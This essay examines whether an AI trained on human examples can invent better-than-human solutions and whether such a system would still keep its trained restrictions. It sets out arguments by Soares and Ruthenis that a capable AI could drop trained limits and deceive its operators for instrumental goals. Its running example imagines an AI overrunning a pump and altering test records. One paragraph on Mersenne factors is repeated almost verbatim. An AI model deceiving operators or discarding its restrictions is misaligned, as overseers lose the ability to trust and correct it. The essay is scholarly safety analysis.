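# Whether an AI trained on human examples can invent better solutions than ours and still keep its trained limits

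## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety researchers disagree about whether an AI system trained on human examples can find better solutions than any human has found. They also disagree about whether a system that can would still keep to the limits its makers trained into it.

Suppose a company trains an AI on forty years of its drawings to design cold plates, the metal blocks that carry heat away from electronics. The AI also learns that it must not run the test pump above its rated pressure without asking, and that it must not alter test records. An engineer asks it for a plate that cools better than any in the archive. The channels in the old drawings all run straight because machinists cut them with a milling tool, but the best plate may need channels that curve and branch. To find that design, the AI would have to drop a habit that every drawing taught it. But it learned the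 pump rule from examples too, so the engineer has reason to ask whether an AI that can drop the habit can also drop the rule.

### Terms from machine learning

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a procedure called gradient descent changes these numbers in small steps, each in a direction that improves the model's score. The *training distribution* is the range of situations and examples the system learned from, including how often each appeared. For the engineer's AI, this is the archive and the lessons about rules. A situation unlike those in training is *out of distribution*. This is a matter of degree, since a plate slightly wider than any in the archive is barely out of distribution, while a request for a new principle of cooling is far out of it.

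A *human demonstration* is a record of a person doing a task, used as an example to learn from. It can be a text, the moves of a game or a finished drawing. *Imitation training* trains a model to predict or reproduce what people wrote or did. Language models first learn by a form of imitation training called next-word prediction. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might follow (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). If it gave the actual next word a probability p, its penalty is −log p. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Over a whole body of text, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people actually continued such passages in each way. Some of those continuations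 are wrong, because any such body of text contains errors and half-truths, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

Predicting the next word can require knowledge of more than words. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A report describes a patient with sudden confusion and tremors, and breaks off before the ammonia reading. The next word could be "elevated" or "normal". To predict it well, a model needs to have learned something about how the body works as well as how doctors write.

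*Outcome-based training* is reinforcement learning that rewards results, however the system reached them. The engineer's AI might propose thousands of plates while a simulator computes how hot the electronics get with each one. Training would then strengthen whatever led to the cooler plates, and the winning layout could be one that no person has ever drawn. The distinction between outcome-based training and imitation is not sharp, because a system that imitates only people's finished products can arrive at them by very alien steps. Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grant-maker, recorded this point in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

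*Generalisation* is success on cases that did not occur in training. Thane Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) gives the example of a language model that is told "vulpnftj" equals −1 and correctly answers that 3 plus "vulpnftj" is 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that string used as a variable. Rules have to generalise too. The company wants the rule about the pump to hold on days and for tests unlike any in the training examples.

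### From invention to broken restrictions

This section reconstructs the argument from essays by Soares and by Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). Neither of them set it out in numbered steps.

(1) We want from a general mind some solutions better than any that humans have shown it.

(2) It can find these only if it can depart from the patterns it learned from human examples.

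(3) What lets it depart from them is one general faculty, which works on any learned pattern.

(4) Trained restrictions are learned patterns.

(5) So a mind able to find such solutions can also depart from its trained restrictions.

The conclusion follows from (2), (3) and (4). Premises (2) and (3) imply that a mind that finds such solutions has a faculty for departing from any learned pattern, and by (4) its trained restrictions are among those patterns. Premise (1) is meant to rule out the easy way to avoid the conclusion, which is to give up on such solutions and build a mind without the faculty. Ruthenis thinks such a mind would be safe but of little use, because it could recombine what people already know but would contribute no new results to science or engineering.

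The argument depends most on premise (3), and Soares defended a similar premise in *Truth and Advantage* (2023). Suppose developers want an AI never to notice that the Earth is round. While the AI is weak, they can feed it flat-earth tracts. A more capable AI learns trigonometry, how shadows fall, and, from maps, where the Egyptian cities of Alexandria and Syene lie. It can then reason as Eratosthenes did. He knew that at noon on midsummer's day the sun stood overhead in Syene but about seven degrees off the vertical in Alexandria. Seven degrees is roughly a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth must be round, with a circumference about fifty times the distance between the cities. The developers cannot prevent this inference by training against trigonometry, or against the kind of learning that produced it, without ruining the AI for other work.

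Developers might hope to catch the belief early, while the AI is only slightly confident of it, since gradient descent moves in small steps. Soares replies that the small steps may instead be in what the AI learns beforehand, a partial understanding of trigonometry, shadows and maps, all of it useful and none of it suspicious. Once the AI understands enough of these, it can reach the conclusion all at once. If the developers block one route to the belief, the AI will later find another, because facts about the world are connected.

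The example so far concerns what an AI comes to know. Premises (4) and (5) concern what it does, and Soares reaches them by an analogy between truths and advantages. The developers let the AI know that the Earth is round but train it to "flinch" from ever using the fact. The flinch attaches to the ways of thinking the AI had during training. As the AI acquires more abstract ways of thinking, it may reach the same advantage through thoughts it was never trained to flinch from. Soares admits that he claims this "without much defense". This leaves a real gap, because explaining how a mind discovers facts does not settle what it will do with them.

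Ruthenis reaches premise (3) by a different route. He argues that an AI that could engineer nanotechnology but not deceive is as impossible as one that could drive red cars but not blue ones. He applies this even to pure mathematics: a system that can invent a new field of it must be able to form and use concepts unlike any it has met, and so has the basic machinery for inventing deception. He bases this on the view that generality is a single property, which a mind either has or lacks. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* makes a closely related argument that relies on change rather than a special faculty. It argues that a highly capable mind needs a source of new knowledge, that this source changes the mind deeply as it works, and that no constraint survives deep change unless something forces it to.

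Premise (5) uses "can", which is weaker than "will". To get from ability to danger, these writers add that some aims, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and removing obstacles, are useful for almost any purpose. These aims are usually called *instrumental goals*. A restriction that interferes with such a goal is a lasting disadvantage to the system, and Soares stresses that no malice is needed. He argues that deceiving its operators would help an AI with some task, and that this is a fact about the world, which training the AI does not change.

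### The sceptic's argument

Many people doubt that training on human data could ever produce the mind the argument describes. Their reasoning also fits into a few steps.

(a) A model learns only truths that its training data imply.

(b) Solutions better than any human one are not among those truths.

(c) So the model cannot find such solutions.

In *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a careful version of the argument, limited to next-word prediction on a fixed body of text. He argues that such training brings a model ever closer to the distribution of text on the web, which contains no superintelligent behaviour, so a closer approximation will not contain any either. He adds that a half-trained model might overshoot its data for a time, then fall back as further training fits it more closely to the data, much as children learning English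 say "goed" before they settle on "went". His argument does not apply to outcome-based training, because its target is no longer the distribution of human text.

Other versions of the argument make broader claims. *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* considers the hypothesis that people can extend their knowledge into unfamiliar domains, whereas models only fill in the space between their training examples. The popular version is that AI systems merely mimic, parrot or predict the next word. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* groups this with statements that are rarely false as worded but still mislead. Much of the argument depends on what "imply" means in (a). Tables of planetary positions in some sense implied the laws of planetary motion long before anyone derived them, and a sceptic who counts such laws as implied by the data has given up most of (b).

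The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Premise (5) only describes what a mind could do if it could find solutions beyond the human ones. A sceptic who accepts (c) can grant every premise of the first argument and still hold that training on human data will never produce such a mind. Ruthenis himself held nearly this view of the language models of 2023. He described their ideas as stale, "bounded variations on the known", and put the chance that GPT-4 was already a weak general intelligence below 2 percent. He expected a different design to supply what was missing, probably within ten years.

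The debate took this form in 2022, when Soares predicted a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*. This is a point at which AI systems begin to work well in domains far beyond their training, but their alignment fails to generalise with their abilities. Late that year he raised a related difficulty with Karnofsky, and both *Truth and Advantage* and Karnofsky's summary of the exchange appeared in March 2023. Ruthenis's essay had appeared by early May. Ruthenis attributed the general outlook to Yudkowsky, Soares and the researcher John Wentworth, though he did not claim to speak for them. He noted that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the staff of the major AI companies did not share it.

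Steven Byrnes surveyed the literature in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (January 2025). He also presented the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities, but came out mostly pessimistic. Millidge's essay followed in August. Yudkowsky and Soares answered the sceptics in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, also in their supplement. They argued that nothing in principle stops a student from surpassing its teacher, but conceded that the models of early 2025 were "not quite there yet". In a later note they added that AI systems had begun to do novel mathematical work.

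### Two meanings of "learned constraint"

The learned constraints on the engineer's AI can be of two kinds. A *competence limit* is something a system cannot do because its training did not equip it to. If the AI draws only straight channels because it doesn't understand how coolant flows through branching ones, that is a competence limit. A *trained restriction* is something a system could do but was trained not to do, such as running the pump above its rated pressure.

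Premise (2) is about competence limits. To invent the better plate, the AI must become able to do something its examples did not teach. Premise (4) is about trained restrictions, and (5) moves from an AI that has exceeded its teachers' abilities to one that can drop their prohibitions. This step looks smaller than it is because the argument uses the word "depart" for both. Overcoming a competence limit gives a system a new ability, while dropping a restriction changes only whether it uses an ability it already had. For example, a chemist who discovers a new synthesis does not become more willing to falsify a laboratory notebook as a result.

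Soares and Ruthenis can reply that the two are connected, because a restriction learned in terms of old concepts may not cover what a system does with new ones. Suppose the AI devises a way of testing plates by vibration, without the pump. The vibration overloads the rig just as badly as excess pressure would, but the AI learned the rule as one about pressure. The restriction then fails to generalise, without any defiance by the AI. Ruthenis has this in mind when he writes that a learned tendency to protect humans would count against harmful plans only in some mental contexts, or only for some kinds of harm.

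He makes two further claims. One is that a general mind could rebuild an ability that its developers had erased, which would overcome a competence limit. The other is that it could recognise a restriction as a restriction and get rid of it, much as people go to therapy to lose a phobia. Each of the three claims needs its own evidence. For example, an AI that relearns how to deceive after its makers removed the skill has not yet shown that it would set aside a rule against deceiving.

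The sceptic's argument deals only with competence limits. Steps (a) to (c) give no reason to think that a restriction will hold, because breaking one takes no invention. Human writing contains many accounts of people who exceed the rated pressure and then alter the records to hide it, so even a model that could only imitate its data would have plenty of examples to follow.

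## What it means for a mind to be general

Premises (1) and (3) both contain the word "general", which writers on AI use in at least three senses. Whether premise (3) is plausible depends a good deal on which sense its defenders mean.

### Universality, breadth and learning ability

*Universality* is the ability to model anything, given enough time and memory. It concerns what a mind could do in principle, so even a slow and ignorant mind can have it. *Breadth* is competence in many areas. *Learning ability* is the ability to become skilled quickly in an unfamiliar area.

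A mind can have breadth, the ability to learn new things, or universality without having the other two. If the engineer's AI had trained on pumps, alloys, chip layouts and contract law as well as cold plates, it would have breadth, but it might still be unable to work with a coolant that behaves unlike anything in its data. An apprentice in the same workshop has little breadth, yet may understand the new coolant after a week of tests. A desktop computer is universal, apart from the limits of its memory, because it can run any program, but without software it has no knowledge and cannot learn.

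*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes definitions of general intelligence based on what an AI can already do from those based on what it can learn to do. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, meaning every environment that a computer could simulate. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined it as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". His measure of efficiency accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how hard it was to generalize to the new tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, the one that needed ten rounds of practice is more intelligent than the one that needed ten million.

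Premise (1) requires very little generality. A better cold plate is a new solution in one field, so a specialist could provide it. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program built to predict the shapes of proteins, which set a new standard of accuracy for that task. Premise (2) requires learning ability, because a system that departs from its examples has to learn something they did not contain. Breadth can help the system do this, but does not guarantee that it will. For example, an AI that knows about river deltas may see their use in a cold plate. Premise (3) requires the most generality, because a single faculty must combine learning ability with the reach of universality. None of the definitions implies that such a faculty exists.

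### Ruthenis's case for a threshold

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that general intelligence does exist, and that a mind has either all of it or none. He mainly compares it to *Turing-completeness*, a property of sets of rules for handling data. A set of rules is Turing-complete if a machine that follows them could carry out any computation, given unlimited memory and time. A simple pocket calculator can add and multiply, but no sequence of key presses will make it sort a list of names, and making it faster wouldn't change that. A programmable computer can sort names, play chess and imitate the calculator, and with enough memory it can imitate every other computer. The threshold is sharp, and a machine just below it is far weaker than one just above it.

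Ruthenis's second analogy is with probability theory. Only one set of rules for handling uncertainty satisfies a few simple conditions on consistent reasoning, so anything that reasons correctly must follow those rules. He takes this as a sign that there may also be only one way of being general.

He then argues that human minds are general. We can imagine any mathematical object, and we can combine many objects into a new one with its own rules, as when many traders form a market. We can also learn both the rules a ball obeys and the different rules its particles obey. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, then we can understand anything that is not too large for our memory, and pen and paper help with that limit. He thinks any capable mind needs this ability because it has to act in a world much larger than itself. It cannot store the world in full detail, so it must work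 with summaries, and it cannot know in advance which kind it will need next.

Every laptop is Turing-complete, so general intelligence must require more than that. When commenters pressed him on this, Ruthenis split the requirement in two. A mind needs a way to build a description of any new environment and a way of planning that can use any such description. He reserves the name "general intelligence" for the planning. In his example, an animal that finds an unfamiliar fruit eats it, likes or dislikes the taste, and so learns what the fruit is and whether to eat it at the same time. A human can form a concept from a description alone, then work out what to do about it without any trial. He says such planning "scales as fast as the world-model", meaning the mind can use each new concept as soon as it has formed it.

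Ruthenis illustrates general intelligence with tic-tac-toe. He imagines a person who has lost all memory of the game. She is told the rules and has an hour to think before she plays a few rounds against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects her to win comfortably. He grants that she may play practice games in her head, but he doubts that she would start with random moves and slowly notice which ones do well. He thinks she would study the rules and soon see that the centre is a good square to take. Four of the eight winning lines pass through the centre, compared with three through each corner and two through each of the remaining squares. She can work this out without playing a game, and Ruthenis takes general intelligence to be whatever makes such an analysis possible.

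Ruthenis's tic-tac-toe example proves less than he needs. A short program given only the rules can try every order of filling the nine squares (at most 362,880) and then play perfectly without practice, yet it is plainly not a general mind. He could answer that a programmer gave the program its representation of the board and its search method, while the person finds both herself. But even though she has forgotten tic-tac-toe, she still starts out knowing what turns and lines are and why one might block an opponent.

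An ability can come in degrees even if it requires something that is all-or-nothing. Only a living person can play the violin, for example, but some people play it better than others. Ruthenis argues for a threshold for minds by claiming that general planning is all-or-nothing, but that claim does not follow from the premise that general planning requires Turing-completeness, which is all-or-nothing.

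Ruthenis does allow that generality can be stronger or weaker in the minds that have it. One commenter asked whether any humans have it and, if so, why an AI that acquired it would not just be like a human. Ruthenis replied that nearly all humans have it, but that in us it gets limited computing power and cannot rewrite our instincts. An AI might also have only a weak form at first, just as *Homo sapiens* spent thousands of years hunting and gathering with a modern brain before building any civilisation. He therefore predicts that the system's internal workings will change suddenly, but that the change in what it can visibly do may come somewhat later. This makes the thesis hard to test, and he concedes that an outside observer could hardly tell a weak general mind from a large stock of fixed skills. He does suggest one test, which is to withhold known discoveries from an AI's training data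 and see whether it can make them again.

### The replies about a low threshold

In the longest reply, a commenter called cfoster0 agreed that Turing-completeness has a sharp threshold but pointed out that the threshold is very low. Rule 110, for example, is Turing-complete, though it is only a row of cells that are each on or off, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Engineers crossed this threshold decades ago, and computers have become more useful since then mostly because of more memory and better programs. If minds are similar, there is no great threshold ahead of us.

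cfoster0 then asked where exactly Ruthenis located the threshold. It might be in the architecture of a mind, but then it is the low one, and many animals have passed it along with us. It might be in the algorithm the mind uses to learn or plan. General algorithms already exist, though, and they are inefficient. A theoretical agent called AIXI considers every computable model of its surroundings and plans with all of them, and as far as cfoster0 knew, practical approximations to it had brought nothing like the gains that came from other improvements. Or the threshold might be in content, meaning the concepts, facts and methods that a mind has gathered. cfoster0 agreed that an enormous difference in content separates humans from other animals. But people built it up gradually, once language and culture allowed them to pool what each of them had learned.

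On this account, the tic-tac-toe player succeeds largely because of what others have taught her. The comparison with animals is also unfair, because nobody can explain the rules to a chimpanzee and see how it plays after an hour.

Ruthenis answered that language and culture depend on the threshold, because a mind that cannot plan with new abstractions has no use for the words that convey them. In his view, saying that humans have culture already implies that they have the general property. cfoster0 replied that language models appeared to have language without any universal planner, and that culture alone was the simpler explanation. Ruthenis denied that the models of 2023 had language in the relevant sense, and both ended by looking to empirical evidence to settle the question. cfoster0 has the stronger argument on one point, because Ruthenis's evidence for a special property is the gap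 between humans and animals, and if culture can explain that gap, it is no longer evidence for the property.

In a written exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested why culture may have looked like a threshold for humans without being one for AI. He argued that culture made a sharp difference to humans because there was no other intelligent species from which we could have learned it more gradually. AI systems can learn from us, he added, and people will make up for whatever the systems cannot yet do. Yudkowsky replied that something like this was part of why he expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it was powerful enough to bypass human economies altogether. He seems to accept that people will smooth the early effects of AI, but not that they will keep doing so.

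Another commenter on Ruthenis's essay accepted that universality is binary but rejected his conclusion. The commenter argued that the complexity and generality of what a system has learned increase fairly steadily, and at some point become great enough to make it universal. On this view, crossing that threshold need not cause a sudden jump, and the language models of 2023 might already have been universal. Ruthenis objected that a universal system can build new ideas on its own earlier ones without waiting for outside feedback, and so can improve through its own thinking. The commenter agreed that this would be a new feedback loop, but saw no reason why it should be much stronger than existing ones, such as AI that helps researchers build better AI.

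Another participant used the geometric series to show how steady growth can lead to an abrupt change. Each term in the series is r times the one before it, as in a + ra + r²a and so on. As long as r is positive and below 1, the terms add up to a/(1 − r). The total is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9. When r reaches 1, the total has no limit. Here r can represent the average number of further ideas that each new idea leads to. A mind at 0.9 gets ten ideas for every one it starts with, and a mind at 1 never runs out. If generality works like this, Ruthenis is right that there is a threshold but wrong that everything below it is useless for new science, since a mind just short of it would already be very productive.

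Some readers could not find a stable meaning for the thesis. One wrote that when they tried to treat general intelligence as binary, they wavered between doubting that humans have it and believing that most animals and language models do. Another observed that gradient descent on a large neural network seems to fit Ruthenis's definition, since it can learn almost anything. Ruthenis replied that gradient descent needs a person to choose what counts as success, and to choose again when the environment changes, whereas a general mind would do this itself. His reply helps clarify the definition, but it also adds the requirement that the learner set its own targets, which has no counterpart in Turing-completeness.

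### Broad training and the Moon landing

Yudkowsky does not consider humans fully general. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that if we were, we would be as good at programming as we are at running or throwing things. He imagined a more general mind that could reprogram itself a little when it met something unfamiliar, and then be as well adapted to that as to anything else.

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope answered him in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Pope argued that evolution gave us a learning process biased towards what helped our ancestors survive, rather than the skills themselves. He thinks the most powerful learning processes are simple and general, and that what a learner can do depends mostly on its data. His evidence is the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. Its inventors developed it for language,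 but with almost no changes it has also learned to recognise images, navigate computer games and process sound. Pope added that people already reprogram themselves by changing their own training data, for example when they read a book about an unfamiliar subject, ask people who know it or run experiments.

Yudkowsky had also pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, does not get smarter as it runs. This matters for premise (2) because a mind that cannot learn while running has to find new solutions using what it learned in training. Pope replied that engineers choose to separate acting from learning. The developers of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, updated it only after finished games but could have updated it after each move. Some systems do learn continuously, and they do not need vastly less data than systems that don't. Language models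 can also learn a task from instructions within a conversation, although they don't usually retain what they learned afterward. Pope conceded that AI systems were worse than humans at continuous learning but considered this a difference of degree.

The Moon landing is a good test of these views because each side can cite it as evidence. Humans evolved in Africa, where nothing resembled a flight to the Moon. If evolution was our training, the crew of Apollo 11 were about as far out of distribution as anyone has been, and it is natural to credit some general faculty of the human brain. Pope instead counts the experiences of one lifetime as the training data, and says evolution only designed the learner. Neil Armstrong had already worked as a test pilot and rehearsed the landing in simulators and in a flying trainer whose jet engine carried five-sixths of its weight, to imitate the Moon's weaker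 gravity. Wernher von Braun, who directed the development of the Saturn V rocket, had earlier built the V-2 for Nazi Germany. NASA also approached the goal in stages. Apollo 8 only circled the Moon, and Apollo 10's lunar module came within about 15 kilometres of the surface before turning back.

Still, somebody had to go beyond the examples. When the engineers designed the trainer, nobody had landed on the Moon, so they had to work out from physics what a landing would be like. That is the same kind of reasoning as in the tic-tac-toe example, but Pope counts many thousands of small leaps, made by different people over centuries, instead of a single leap from the savannah to the Moon. Most of those small leaps started from something someone else had written down.

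This supports premise (2), because each of those steps departed a little from what its author had learned. It helps premise (3) less, because if small steps are enough, the Moon landing is not evidence of a faculty that can break any pattern. Ruthenis would say that the general faculty produces the steps, since he describes it as an algorithm for deriving such improvements systematically. A reply from cfoster0 applies here too. Some strategies, such as trial and error or the scientific method, help almost everywhere, but they are so abstract that they contribute little to a solution compared with the details people discover by using them.

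### Doubts that humans are general

Ruthenis's case starts from the premise that humans prove general intelligence exists. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They argue that we are good at what our ancestors needed to survive, and mistake this for being good at everything. People call the chess champion Magnus Carlsen brilliant, for instance, but he is good at chess only compared with other humans, and it is not especially hard to write a program that plays far better.

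Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this confuses general with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Ruthenis makes much the same claim, so the reply from Goldfeder and colleagues applies to him too. They doubt that the brain is even approximately Turing-complete. Even if it is, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

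That last remark weakens one piece of Ruthenis's evidence. When cfoster0 asked him what we would observe if no general property existed, he said we would see animals succeed in ways we could never understand. An octopus, for example, would perform a sequence of actions that always worked out well for it, and no human could ever see why. We observe nothing like this, so he concludes that we can understand anything. But a mind with blind spots might not recognise such a case.

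Goldfeder and colleagues also make a weaker argument, based on the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, no optimisation method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does well on some problems must do badly on others. But most of the problems in that average have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. The world is full of patterns, and the theorem does not rule out a method that is good at finding those.

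In place of general intelligence, the same paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal for AI research. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that are beyond us. It would be measured by how fast it learns new skills. The paper acknowledges that this is close to Chollet's definition, so it rejects the word "general" but keeps the idea of learning ability. Its disagreement with Ruthenis is therefore narrower than it looks. Humans can deceive people, so a system that could learn to exceed us at any human task could learn to deceive people better than we do. The paper still expects the best systems to be specialists. It argues that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either, unless it divides itself into specialists internally.

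Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, keep the term "general intelligence" but deny that it refers to a single capacity. They define it as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they see no neutral way to score it. If someone listed every type of task, gave each a weight and added up the results, another equally reasonable set of weights could give a very different total. Humans look general partly because we pick tasks that suit us. We cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and in the deep sea or interstellar space almost all our plans would fail.

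Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far above us in some areas and below us in others, and prone to mistakes that few humans would make even where it is brilliant. They argue that a silly error therefore does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that a high score on an IQ test does not show that it has broad abilities. Their argument is about breadth, so it does not refute Ruthenis, who is describing a mechanism. A single mechanism could produce very uneven results if it had much more knowledge to work with in some fields than in others. But if an AI's abilities vary as widely as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, the engineer can infer little about its other abilities from its talent for cold plates, and Ruthenis's claim that a genius engineer must also be a capable schemer needs separate support.

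Premise (3) would still be in doubt even if Ruthenis were right about the threshold, as one of his own examples shows. He imagines an AI that can rewrite its mental routines at will, and a second AI that deletes the first one's routine for writing perfect Python programs whenever it appears. He says the first AI's general intelligence is complete, yet the whole system can never become good at writing Python. He thinks humans are in a similar position, with a general intelligence that has no access to certain regions of the mind. Such a mind can think about any of its own habits but cannot change all of them. Ruthenis expects advanced AI systems to have more power over themselves than we do, but that prediction does not follow from the claim that generality is all-or-nothing.

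## Whether a model can learn truths its training data do not imply

The sceptic argues that even a fully general model trained on human data cannot discover solutions better than any human one, because it learns only truths that the data imply (premise a), and such solutions are not among those truths (premise b). "Imply" can mean five different things here, and the argument works in only one of these senses.

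### Five senses of "implied by the data"

In the narrowest sense, data imply only what they explicitly contain. For example, the engineer's archive might record that a certain cold plate kept its chip at 61 degrees. Premise (b) is true in this sense, because the archive has no drawing of a plate better than the best one in it. But premise (a) is false, because models routinely handle sentences and sums that nobody has written down.

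In another sense, data imply whatever follows from them with certainty, as a channel's volume follows from its dimensions. Premise (a) is still false in this sense, because much of what a model learns is only likely given its data. If copper plates beat steel ones in five hundred tests, a model will predict that copper will win the next test too, although the results don't prove it. Premise (b) is now false as well. If the training data include a textbook on heat and fluid flow along with the drawings, the laws in the textbook determine, to a good approximation, how well any layout will cool, including layouts nobody has drawn.

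If "imply" also covers what the data make probable, (a) is nearly true, apart from lucky guesses, but (b) is false. Suppose the test records show that short channels cool better than long ones, and that the last few centimetres of a long channel add almost no cooling. These records make it probable that many short branches would cool better than one long channel, even if every plate in the archive has long channels.

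Some consequences of the data take enormous computation to reach. Suppose the engineer divides a plate into 1,000 small squares, each of which can be metal or channel. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible layouts, a number with 302 digits. The textbook laws determine which layout is best, but no computer could try every layout. If we count such remote consequences as implied, (a) is again nearly true and (b) is false, because the best layout is one of them. A shortage of computation keeps the AI from finding that layout, whereas the sceptic's argument is about a shortage of data.

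Finally, some truths do not follow from the data however long anyone reasons. In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous computer scientist gives an example. If he tells you he has three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence could work out the sex of the third. Whether a new coolant will corrode a new solder may be such a question if nobody has ever put the two together. Both premises are true in these cases, so the sceptic is right about solutions that depend on missing observations, unless the model can make its own observations.

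### What information theory rules out

Information theory makes this limit exact. Let W stand for some facts about the world, D for the training data and M for the trained model. The *mutual information* I(W;D) is the number of bits by which knowing D reduces, on average, our uncertainty about W. If the world affects the model only through the data, then

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;D).

This is the *data processing inequality*, which means that no training method can give the model more information about W than the data contain.

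Suppose the new solder is equally likely to survive the coolant or to fail, which is one bit of uncertainty. A technician tested it and wrote the result in a notebook, but one in ten such entries is wrong. After reading the entry, we still have about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the notebook contains about 0.53 bits of information about the solder. A model trained on the notebook can contain at most the same amount. If nobody ran the test, and nothing else in the archive depends on the answer, neither the notebook nor the model contains any information about whether the solder survives. The model might still guess correctly, but over many such questions it would be right only half the time.

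The condition that the world affects the model only through the data is strict. An engineer who corrects the model's mistakes or connects it to a test rig gives it another source of information. So does a designer who builds in an assumption that happens to be true of the world. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* treats such assumptions as knowledge and points out that they must also come from somewhere.

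The inequality does not limit mathematical discovery. In this theory, information measures uncertainty about things that could have turned out differently, and a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise. Its probability is 1, so it carries log₂(1/1) = 0 bits of information, even if nobody knows it. When W is a mathematical truth, both sides of the inequality are therefore zero, whatever a model can prove.

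In 1876, for example, the mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number, but his method did not reveal its factors. Frank Nelson Cole announced them in 1903:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

In 1876 Édouard Lucas proved that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but nobody knew its factors until Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903. Anyone who understood multiplication already had all the data needed to find them, and once they were known, anyone could check them with pencil and paper. A model trained only on texts from before 1903 could in principle have found the factors, and so learned something that its data implied but no human knew.

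*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* uses a similar problem to distinguish between what data imply and what a reasoner can infer from them in practice. A map and a list of cities determine the shortest round trip through those cities. But 20 cities already allow about 60 million billion round trips, and nobody could ever try all the trips through a few hundred. Yet mathematicians have found provably shortest trips through tens of thousands of cities, using methods much better than trying every one. The computation needed to find a truth therefore depends on the methods a reasoner knows, and a reasoner can discover better methods.

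### Information for reasoners with limited computation

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard theory misdescribes learning because it assumes unlimited computation. One of the paper's puzzles is AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning procedure both fit in a short program. By the standard measures, the trained player contains hardly more information than that short program, but storing what it learned takes megabytes.

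They propose a measure of what a learner with limited time can extract from data. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Each program has a length |P| in bits. It also leaves part of the data unexplained, and the average size of that part is E[log₂ 1/P(X)] bits. Now choose the program that makes the total

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

as small as possible. The length of this program is the *epiplexity* of the data, S_T(X), and the unexplained part is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with this much time can find and use. The entropy measures what still looks random to it. A long series of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because no program does better than one that gives every series the same probability. The series 010101... has almost none either, because a tiny program explains it completely.

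To illustrate the measure, Finzi and colleagues trained models on rows of on-off cells like those of Rule 110. The models had to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps under three rules. Under rule 15, they soon predicted perfectly and had little left to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the results look random to anyone who cannot carry out the whole calculation. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more training, and the epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short, so a rule's length does not determine how much a model can learn from the data it produces.

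This matters for premise (a) because a learner sometimes needs an ability that the source of its data did not use. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a murder mystery that eventually names the killer. A model that can predict the name must have worked out who did it, but the author may have chosen the killer before writing the clues.

Finzi and colleagues built a small mathematical version of this. A program generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table of the odds that each of eight symbols would follow each of the others. The models received only part of the table. To predict a sequence well, they had to use the odds they were given and estimate the rest by counting which symbols had followed which so far. The models learned to do both, although the program that generated the data never estimated anything.

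Such abilities can take a lot of computation to learn. In another experiment, the model had to predict the result of applying rule 30 four times to 32 cells, without seeing the starting state of some of them. Each hidden cell doubled the number of possible starting states, and the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

These experiments show that a model can learn a method that played no part in producing its data. They do not show that training on human text produces better solutions than human ones. Millidge could accept all of these results and still point out that a model rewarded for predicting mysteries gets no reward for writing better mysteries than people do. Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any given new task. They trained some chess models on games that listed the final position before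 the moves, which made the moves harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. These models were later better at judging which side was ahead than models trained in the usual order, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

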